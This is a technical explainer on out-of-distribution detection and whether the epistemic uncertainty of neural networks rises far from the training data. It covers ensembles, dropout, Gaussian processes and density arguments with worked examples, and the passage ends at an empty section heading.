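# Out-of-distribution detection as a test of deep learning uncertainty, and the out-of-distribution data it requires

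## What do epistemic uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection mean?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as a machine learning model's training data. Suppose a neural network has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs, and a user gives it a photograph of an aeroplane. The network can only output "cat" or "dog", with a probability attached, and that probability can be high even though the aeroplane looks like neither animal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain that the network may be very confident if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

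A detector is an extra step that scores each input and flags those that seem unlike the training data, so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar scene, warns the driver and hands over control. Many detectors base their score on the network's own uncertainty, on the reasoning that training has taught the network little about such inputs. Researchers also use detection to judge new methods of estimating uncertainty, and count it in a method's favour if it separates the aeroplanes from the cats and dogs.

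### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

A training set is a sample from some distribution of inputs. In a distribution of pet photographs, for example, ordinary pets are common, odd ones are rare and aeroplanes are absent. In-distribution (ID) inputs are new draws from the same distribution as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which some authors call "out-of-domain", are draws from a different one. Because the definition depends on where an input comes from, a strange input isn't necessarily OOD. A photograph of a hairless cat may be a rare draw from the pet distribution. Anomaly and outlier detection aim to find such oddities and, as Li and colleagues note, need not involve a change of distribution.

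The two kinds of change that matter most are semantic shift and covariate shift. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that the model never learned, like the aeroplane, so every answer available to the model is wrong. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label is still one of the learned classes, as when photographs of dogs become noisy or are replaced by cartoons of dogs.

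Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data, from near-OOD (very similar) to far-OOD (clearly different). In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a broad benchmark for detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) apply this distinction to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as birds and trucks. Their near-OOD pictures show other objects, such as bottles and apples, while their far-OOD pictures show digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they classed the datasets on which existing detectors did badly as near-OOD. The finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the groups were defined.

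Researchers disagree about how much of this should count as OOD. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, complained early on that the problem had no standard definition. Most detection work focuses on semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues go further and class covariate-shifted images as ID, since a blurry dog should still get the label "dog". By contrast, Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. Flagging such a dog would therefore be an error under Zhang and colleagues' definition but correct under Valdenegro-Toro's.

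Formal definitions have not settled what counts as OOD. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed that a distribution is OOD, roughly, if almost all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Taken literally, this would make a collection of cartoon dogs OOD for a network trained on photographs, which is hard to reconcile with their decision to treat covariate shift as ID. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a defined boundary for ID data. If an image degrades step by step and the classifier's accuracy falls with it, no particular step marks the exit from the distribution. New classes are easier to judge (a dinosaur is clearly foreign to CIFAR-10), but building a test set from them still takes judgement. One attempt at a cleaner benchmark kept only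 the images that two annotators had independently labelled OOD, which left out the less clear ones.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The uncertainty in a prediction has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself, so more training data would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro compares it to measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading varies slightly and taking a hundred more doesn't make any single reading less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. His example is a network trained on images of a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats but would improve with more photographs of them.

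An aeroplane picture given to the cat-dog network is a case of epistemic uncertainty, at least in principle. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi et al., 2021) discusses the same situation with a bird, and notes that the picture is a valid input for a different task. The survey lists unknown inputs among the causes of epistemic uncertainty, but adds that some methods put this case in a separate category, distributional uncertainty.

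To put numbers on the two parts, researchers usually start from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For class probabilities p(y) it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where the sum runs over the classes and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. A prediction of (1, 0) has entropy 0. With two classes the maximum is ln 2, about 0.693, which (0.5, 0.5) attains.

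A single prediction cannot show which source its entropy comes from. Separating them takes several predictions for the same input, each from a different version of the network that fits the training data about equally well. The decomposition then reads

mutual information = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

The first term on the right is the total uncertainty, and the second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty within each version's own prediction. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights, which is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the versions give the same prediction.

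Three cases with two versions of the cat-dog network show how this works. Each pair gives the probability of cat, then of dog.

| First prediction | Second prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the first row the predictions average to (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 0.693. Each prediction alone has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the mutual information, which measures how much the predictions disagree. The second row has the same average and the same total entropy, but both versions predict (0.5, 0.5), so none of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. This is the right output for a photograph so dark that it could show either animal. In the third row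 both versions predict a cat with probability 0.9, so the mutual information is zero. It would be zero whether the input was an easy photograph of a cat or an aeroplane that both versions mislabelled, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

Manchingal (2025) observes in the doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* that researchers tend to report mutual information for Bayesian models and variance for ensembles, which makes the methods hard to compare.

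### Where the several predictions come from

Deep ensembles are the simplest source of models whose predictions can be compared. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several copies of one network, five by default, on the same data and averaged their predicted probabilities. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples, which was enough to lead them to different solutions. Giving each copy its own random resample of the data, as is common with other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse. The paper also measures disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each copy's prediction from the average. This sum equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of copies.

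Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout sets a random selection of the network's activations to zero at each step, which discourages units from depending too heavily on one another. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, so that each pass of the same input drops a different random selection and gives a slightly different prediction. Under certain assumptions, these passes approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this Bayesian interpretation when the dropout rate doesn't depend on the training data, since any sensible posterior must. They preferred to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

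A Bayesian neural network represents each weight with a probability distribution instead of a single number. Training starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to update it with the data, which gives a posterior distribution. To make a prediction, the network averages the outputs from many sets of weights drawn from the posterior. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for networks with millions of weights, so practical versions approximate it. One common approximation gives each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of parameters.

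The decomposition treats predictions from any method as those of a collection of plausible networks, and uses disagreement among the networks to represent missing knowledge. How well this works depends on whether the networks are varied enough to disagree on inputs where knowledge is missing.

### Scoring a detector

The standard protocol computes a score for every input, where a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD. The score may be the mutual information, the total entropy, or one minus the largest class probability. The operator then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms on ID ones.

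Because the right trade-off varies between applications, most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The AUROC is more usefully read as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input, an interpretation based on *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

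Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two OOD inputs score 0.4 and 0.6. That makes six pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD input at 0.6 scores higher than all three ID inputs, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, doubling every score would leave it unchanged, and a detector can do well on it even if its scores can't be interpreted as probabilities.

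The AUROC also does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, a limitation that Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged. If one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs but wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs, fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags will be OOD.

A second common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. In the small example above, accepting all three ID inputs takes a threshold just over 0.5. The detector then also accepts the OOD input at 0.4, which is half of the OOD inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector named ODIN, reported cutting this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID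 inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. It can differ from FPR95 as defined above, even for the same detector on the same data.

### How detection became a test of uncertainty

Statisticians had studied anomalies and outliers for decades before deep learning researchers took up the problem. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and with a practical way to test it, which is to train a classifier on one public dataset and use another as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into class probabilities that add up to one. Their simple detector used the largest of these probabilities as its score, with a low score indicating that the input was OOD.

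Detection worked better than the probabilities themselves suggested. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, even though noise contains no digits. But real digits usually got even higher confidence, and the AUROC was 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier given photographs of scenes. Detection was worse when the OOD data was more similar to the training data. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, reached 0.80 with tweets as the OOD data but only 0.61 with blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

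The deep ensembles paper appeared two months later, in December 2016, and at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2017. It made the link to uncertainty explicit. The correct uncertainty for a given input is not known, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested for behaviour that a good estimate should show, such as higher uncertainty on unknown classes. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 objects, and trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on everything else in ImageNet. In the first two tests, ensembles were more uncertain than Monte Carlo dropout on the unknown classes, and dropout stayed confident on some of the letters.

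These early experiments did not isolate epistemic uncertainty. The softmax baseline makes only one prediction per input, so there is no disagreement to measure. The main ensemble comparisons used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. The narrower claim that detection tests epistemic uncertainty in particular also requires separating the epistemic part from the aleatoric part.

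That claim is now part of routine practice. In *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) evaluate methods on three standard tasks. In selective prediction, the model abstains on the inputs where its uncertainty is highest and is scored on its accuracy on the rest. They use total uncertainty for this task because either kind of uncertainty can lead to a mistake. In active learning, the model starts with few labelled examples and uses its uncertainty to choose which others a person should label. The third task is OOD detection, which they describe as "most commonly used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty". Their one-sentence justification is that an input from a distribution the predictor has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance.

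## Why should epistemic uncertainty rise far from the training data?

A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs has learned little about aeroplanes, but it takes further argument to conclude that this gap will show up as epistemic uncertainty.

The input density p(x) measures how probable an input is under the training distribution. Aeroplanes have a very low density among pet photographs, so a training set will contain few or none. If each photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from some region of the input space, a training set of 50,000 has about a 95% chance of containing nothing from that region. A network learns only from its training examples, so the data do little to determine its output in such a region. One setting of the weights may label an aeroplane "cat" and another "dog", although both fit the training photographs equally well. Several such networks will therefore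 disagree about the aeroplane, which raises the mutual information. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a drawing of several classifiers that agree on all the observed points and differ in the regions between and beyond them.

Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, argue directly from the definition of epistemic uncertainty that it should be high on OOD inputs, because adding those inputs to the training set would have reduced it. This argument works better for covariate shift than for semantic shift, where adding the new inputs means adding a new class, which changes the task.

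Another argument for high uncertainty far from the training data is caution. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) describes a game in which an opponent chooses the labels outside the training domain to make the predictor's score as bad as possible. One such score is the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities summed over the classes. If the second class is correct, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has a Brier score of 1.62, while (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 whichever class is correct. The best strategy in this game is to trust the trained model inside the domain and give every class the same probability outside it. But the formula for this strategy includes the probability that the input is inside the domain, so applying it requires having already solved the detection problem.

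### A model that counts

The link between scarce data and uncertainty is exact in a model that keeps a separate estimate for each kind of input. Suppose an animal shelter wants to predict whether a new arrival will find a home within a month. It has records of 98 dogs, 49 of which found a home in that time, and no records of iguanas.

For each kind of animal, the model starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution for the rate, with a = s + 1, b = f + 1 and

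variance = ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)).

For iguanas, a and b are both 1, and the variance is 1/12, or 0.083. For dogs, they are both 50, and the variance is 0.0025, about 34 times smaller. The predicted probability is 0.5 for either animal, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases. The mutual information is 0.193 nats for the iguana because the model has no data on iguanas. It is only 0.005 nats for the dog, where the uncertainty comes mostly from variation among dogs.

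When the n records for an animal split evenly, the variance simplifies to 1/(4(n + 3)). An animal that makes up a share p of all arrivals will have about Np of the N records, so its variance is roughly 1/(4(Np + 3)). For common animals the 3 hardly matters, and the variance is roughly inversely proportional to p. For very rare animals the variance approaches 1/12, its value when there are no records. An animal that could arrive but hasn't yet therefore gets the same uncertainty as an animal that can never arrive.

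Even in this example, the variance depends on the outcomes as well as the density of the data. If all 98 dogs had found homes, it would be 0.0001 instead of 0.0025. The model also doesn't account for similarity between categories. If the shelter listed labradoodles separately, the estimate for the first one to arrive would be as uncertain as the estimate for the iguana, however many labradors and poodles had come before it.

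### A model that uses similarity

A Gaussian process lets examples inform predictions about similar inputs. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between them:

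k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

The variance at a new input x\*, after training, is

k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*.

Here K holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, k\* holds those between the training inputs and x\*, σ² is the variance of the noise in the observations, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before training, which is 1 everywhere for this kernel. The second is the reduction due to the data. With a single training point at distance d, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)/(1 + σ²). For a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01 it gives these values:

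| Distance from the training point | Kernel value | Variance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

At distance 3 the training point has almost no effect, so the variance is almost equal to its prior value. Distance matters only relative to the length scale, as *Posterior Covariance Structures in Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows more generally. With a length scale of 3, the variance at distance 3 would be 0.64.

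With more training points, the variance at an input depends mostly on how many of them are nearby. Ten observations at the same input reduce the variance there to 0.001, a tenth of its value after one observation. Adding data elsewhere can't increase it. *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (2019) derives an upper bound on the variance from the number of nearby training points.

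*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) explicitly notes that the observed outputs do not appear in the formula for a Gaussian process's variance. For a given kernel and noise level, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. This makes the Gaussian process about the best case for using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Is epistemic uncertainty inversely proportional to density?

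Some authors go further and claim that epistemic uncertainty is roughly proportional to 1/p(x). The idea goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of a network's output and tested a novelty measure on oil pipeline monitoring. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues credit Bishop with the conjecture and derive it in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995).

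They begin with a model much like the shelter's, which divides the input space into bins and fits one constant in each. If a bin holds n training points and the noise has variance σ², the average of the points has variance σ²/n. A bin of volume V holds about N·p(x)·V of the N training points, so the variance due to uncertainty in the weights is about

σ² / (N·p(x)·V).

The result also extends to generalised linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed functions such as Gaussian bumps. This prediction can also be written as a weighted combination of the training outputs. If nearly all of that weight falls on training points close to x, the same formula holds, with V now being the size of the neighbourhood containing those points.

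The derivation ignores the prior over the weights, which is reasonable only where data is plentiful. It also requires a neighbourhood small enough that the density hardly changes across it. In experiments with one-dimensional inputs, the inverse of the variance followed the density closely where data was dense. This held for three regression models with 1,000 training points and for a neural network with two hidden units and 200 training points. In sparse regions, the neighbourhoods became wide and irregular, and the approximation was expected to break down. The paper describes its validity as "limited at best to regions of high data density".

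The formula fails at low density, where OOD detection needs it. As p(x) approaches zero, the variance it gives grows without bound, whereas Williams and colleagues show that an input with no prior correlation to any training point simply keeps its prior variance. Where the formula does hold, the variance it gives is too small to matter much. In a bin with 100 points, for example, it is one hundredth of the noise variance. Qazaz (1996), in the thesis *Bayesian error bars for regression*, likewise derives an approximate relation in the limit of infinite data, and notes that the contribution of weight uncertainty becomes negligible as the training set grows.

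*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) cites Qazaz for an approximate inverse proportionality that covers both linear models and multi-layer networks, and bases its detector on it. It does not mention that the result is restricted to dense regions. However, a detector only needs uncertainty to be higher on OOD inputs than on ID ones, and there is better support for this than for exact proportionality.

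Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, studied the leverage score, a measure of how much influence a data point has on a fitted model. For a Gaussian process it matches the variance after training, up to a constant factor. For one broad class of kernels, they proved that in the limit of weak regularisation the score is proportional to

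p(x)^(d/(2s) − 1),

where d is the number of input dimensions and s, which must exceed d/2, reflects how smooth the model assumes functions to be. With d = 2 and s = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so a density 100 times lower means a score 10 times higher. Inverse proportionality appears only as s becomes very large, and if s is barely above d/2 the density hardly matters. Their result for regions where the density is exactly zero is more useful for detection. There the score grows faster than it does inside the distribution, so the gap between the two widens without limit. For a Gaussian process with a kernel of this kind, the variance shrinks towards zero inside the distribution as data accumulates but does not shrink away outside it.

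Park and Blei (2023), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, show that in Bayesian linear regression, the predictive variance due to uncertainty in the weights increases linearly with the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density fitted to the training inputs. They propose a similar "density uncertainty criterion" for neural networks, under which a network's variance should be higher for inputs that are less probable in the training data. This link between variance and density can mislead, however. If the training inputs form two clusters, at −2 and 2, the fitted Gaussian peaks at zero, and the regression is most certain in the empty gap between the clusters.

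In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) loosely describe the variance of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as "const − p(x)", where p(x) is the density of the input data. The variance starts at a constant, and the data reduces it by a weighted sum of kernel values. That sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a smooth bump on each training point and adds the bumps up. They warn that such an estimate of p(x) is likely to get much worse as the number of input dimensions grows, and photographs have thousands. Estimating p(x) with a separate generative model has its own difficulties.

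### What the argument assumes

According to D'Angelo and Henning, the central premise is that the plausible hypotheses must agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee this. They imagine a model with only two hypotheses, which give different outputs everywhere. Once the training data has ruled one of them out, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even on inputs unlike anything in the training set. The model therefore needs a wide enough range of hypotheses that some of those that fit the training data disagree elsewhere.

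Narrowing the range of functions a model allows can be sensible. If an engineer knows that a signal is periodic and allows only periodic functions, the model can extrapolate confidently far beyond its data. D'Angelo and Henning found that a Gaussian process restricted in this way predicted periodic data better than one with an RBF kernel. Its confidence was justified, but its uncertainty no longer reflected where the training inputs lay, so it was useless for detecting OOD inputs.

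The model must also measure similarity in a way that matches what people care about. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted slightly to the side, can differ in most of their pixels, so a kernel based on pixel distance could treat the second as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues therefore call for a distance that is meaningful for the data, such as one based on the meaning of sentences. In their example of a weather chatbot, an unusually worded question about rain should count as familiar, while a question on another subject should not, even if it is fluent. Ordinary networks often don't measure distance in this way, and several designs try to make them do so.

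The argument also assumes that OOD inputs have low density under the training distribution, which is not true of every input from a different distribution. If the shelter starts to receive only poodles, the distribution has changed, but the training data already includes poodles, so there is no reason for the model's uncertainty about them to be high. D'Angelo and Henning avoid this problem by counting inputs as OOD only if they are unlikely or impossible under the training distribution.

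Even a few stray training examples can keep epistemic uncertainty from rising far from the rest of the data. Williams and colleagues consider a training set with many points in one region and a single point in another. A model that assumes the same noise level everywhere learns that level from the dense region and becomes highly confident around the lone point too. A single aeroplane mislabelled "cat" in the training set could have a similar effect.

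Finally, a method must sample networks that represent the full range of plausible ones. Sedlmeier and colleagues trained a software agent to cross a small grid from left to right, then swapped the start and goal to create unfamiliar situations. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with networks that had ten output layers, each trained on a different random part of the data. The networks with ten output layers were more uncertain in the swapped grid throughout training, but dropout was at some stages more uncertain in the familiar grid. The density argument applies equally to both methods, so it can't explain the difference.

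### The appeal of a detector with no extra parts

Despite these conditions, researchers now routinely describe epistemic uncertainty as rising far from the training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gave early experimental support for this. In its experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on unrelated test sets, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant. The paper concluded that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations absent from their training data.

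Other authors treat the link between epistemic uncertainty and distance from the training data almost as a definition. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) relates epistemic uncertainty directly to the input density p(x), with low uncertainty where the density is high and high uncertainty where it is low. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) lists significantly higher uncertainty on OOD inputs as one of the basic properties expected of a Bayesian neural network, then tests for it. In his 2026 lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro describes model uncertainty as inversely related to the density of the training data. He illustrates this with a network trained on one stretch of a sine wave. On either side of that stretch, its predictions go wrong and its uncertainty grows.

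*Bayesian Optimization by Kernel Regression and Density-based Exploration* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relies on the link between uncertainty and data density to substitute one for the other. Its algorithm chooses where to take each in a series of expensive measurements, which is usually done using the variance of a Gaussian process. The algorithm instead uses a kernel density estimate, which takes much less computation. In tests with two and five input dimensions, this spread the measurements about as evenly as the variance did, and with ten or more it did slightly better. However, the tests measured how well the points covered the space, not whether uncertainty matched the error in the predictions.

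Uncertainty scores are appealing largely because they come from the network that already does the task, whereas a separate detector has to be designed, trained and maintained alongside it. Sedlmeier and colleagues give this as an advantage over methods that add a generative network. Ancell and colleagues make a similar case after comparing a Bayesian neural network with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce fake inputs and another learns to spot them. The two detected OOD images about equally well, but the Bayesian network also performed the original task, estimating the brightness of an event in an image.

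The method also does not seem to need any OOD data. Ancell and colleagues trained their network on ordinary images and compared the epistemic uncertainty of new inputs with the values the network had produced on a validation set. They still had to make OOD images to measure how well this worked, either by adding unfamiliar noise or by superimposing pictures from another dataset.

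## Does the uncertainty of real neural networks rise out of distribution?

Even exact Bayesian inference can leave a model most certain where it has no data. Take a linear regression that predicts an output as a slope times the input x, so that every line it considers passes through the origin. Suppose the prior on the slope is normal with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the training inputs are −2 and 2. Each training input adds its square to the slope's precision (one divided by its variance), which rises from 1 to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Uncertainty about the slope then gives the prediction at x a variance of

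x²/9.

This variance is 0.44 at the training inputs and 0 at x = 0, where there is no data. Every input between −2 and 2 gets a lower variance than the training inputs. If all ID inputs are at −2 or 2 and the OOD inputs lie between them, a detector based on this variance has an AUROC of 0, the worst possible. It works only for OOD inputs outside the training range, such as x = 10, where the variance is 11.1.

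The calculation is correct. All the lines meet at the origin, so if the true relationship is one of them, the output there is certain. The variance measures how well the prior and the data together determine the output, and they can determine it even at an input unlike any in the training set. Neural networks are far more flexible than a line through the origin, so the functions that fit the training data can disagree more where data is missing, but whether they do depends on the network.

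### Exact inference in very wide networks

D'Angelo and Henning's two-hypothesis model is an extreme case of the same problem. They then asked whether neural networks do better. Practical Bayesian neural networks only approximate the posterior, and the approximation could cause poor detection. To rule out that cause, they studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible.

Each unit in a network sums contributions from every unit in the previous layer. If the weights are independent random draws, with variance inversely proportional to the layer's width, this sum approaches a normal distribution as the layer widens, as the total of many dice rolls does. In the limit of infinite width, the network becomes a Gaussian process, and in regression the Gaussian process's variance formula gives the network's exact uncertainty. The process's kernel depends on the activation function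 that each unit applies to its sum.

A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its kernel is a poor measure of similarity. In the simplest case, with one hidden layer, one input dimension, no bias terms and a weight variance of 1, the kernel for two inputs of the same sign is

k(x, x′) = |x||x′|/2,

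and for inputs of opposite sign it is 0. It equals 0.5 when both inputs are at 1, but 1.5 for inputs at 1 and 3, although these are farther apart. After training at −2 and 2 with a noise variance of 1, the variance is x²/6, so the network is again most certain in the middle of the gap.

Bias terms and extra layers allow more varied functions, but D'Angelo and Henning still found two obstacles to extending the link with density from the RBF kernel to the ReLU kernel. The ReLU kernel's prior variance differs between inputs, and they could not relate the kernel's value to the distance between inputs. They trained a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network on points from two clusters. The Gaussian process's uncertainty followed the clusters closely, but the network's did so much less well.

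Some network architectures do behave like the RBF kernel. With a cosine activation function, the kernel consists mainly of a constant and a term that falls with distance, and D'Angelo and Henning found almost the same uncertainty as with an RBF kernel. A network whose units respond to the distance from a centre also gave similar uncertainty, but it fell again towards the edges of the plot.

They then checked networks of finite width using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding method of drawing samples from the posterior. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. The uncertainty also depended on the prior over the weights. In a one-dimensional example, the same network fit the data well under two different priors, but its uncertainty away from the data differed vastly between them.

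There is less evidence from images. D'Angelo and Henning trained an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 1,000 images for each pair. The most uncertain ID test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain OOD picture of clothing. This shows that the two groups overlap, but not how often a detector would fail. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, a shorter first version of the work, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that the computation required limited their results to low-dimensional problems. The experiments establish that exact inference alone does not guarantee good detection, but they do not show how large networks behave on photographs.

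### A trade-off with generalisation

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that assumptions which help a model generalise can make it worse at detection. Their example is the Gaussian process restricted to periodic functions. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. The marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian criterion for choosing between models, also favoured the periodic one.

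They support this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which is a theoretical bound on test error. It gets tighter when the model fits the training data well and the posterior stays close to the prior. A narrow prior that already contains the right functions satisfies both conditions, but detection needs a broad prior. An engineer who chooses a model by its predictive performance may therefore choose a worse detector.

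This conflict can arise, but it does not always. In the periodic example, the model's predictions outside the training range are good, so flagging those inputs would have little benefit. The conflict is more serious when a prior suits the training region but is wrong elsewhere, because good performance on ID test data cannot reveal the mistake.

### Why a ReLU classifier's uncertainty levels off

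D'Angelo and Henning mostly studied regression. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà proved a result about classifiers when one feature of an input grows without limit. As long as the same units in a ReLU network are active, its raw outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function. These regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one cannot return to it. As the feature grows, the input must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves.

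Inside that final region, the raw score of each class keeps rising or falling at a constant rate. The softmax turns differences between the scores into probabilities, which level off. If the cat score exceeds the dog score by x, for example, the probability of cat is 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10. So a single network usually becomes certain of one class. Ulmer and Cinà show that the largest class probability converges to a fixed value. For ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, they show the same for the entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance between predictions and the mutual information.

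The theorem does not show that the fixed value is low. If the predicted probability of cat goes to 1 in all five members of an ensemble, the mutual information goes to 0. If four members converge to cat and one to dog, it goes to 0.50 nats, well above the value for most ordinary photographs of pets. Ulmer and Cinà expect a reliable detector's uncertainty to keep rising as inputs move away from the data. That is a demanding standard, since even a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel levels off at its prior variance. Detection depends on whether the final level is above the uncertainty of ID inputs, which depends on how much the networks disagree.

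The theorem also requires that, in each of the networks, the linear function in the final region give every feature some effect on every class score. This fails if, for instance, a decision boundary runs exactly parallel to the direction of movement. In one illustration, Ulmer and Cinà found a violation at about 6.3% of the plotted points. The proof covers movement along one feature at a time and holds in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about inputs at a moderate distance. Pixel values have a fixed range and can never approach that limit. The result is more relevant to tables of measurements, such as the hospital records that Ulmer and Cinà use as motivation. They leave open whether it extends to categorical features and to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that is popular in language models.

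The experiments used two crescent-shaped classes in two dimensions. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large regions of constant uncertainty extending away from the data. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. Mutual information was lowest around the training data, as the usual argument predicts, although it also levelled off in places.

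### Ambiguous images that look unfamiliar

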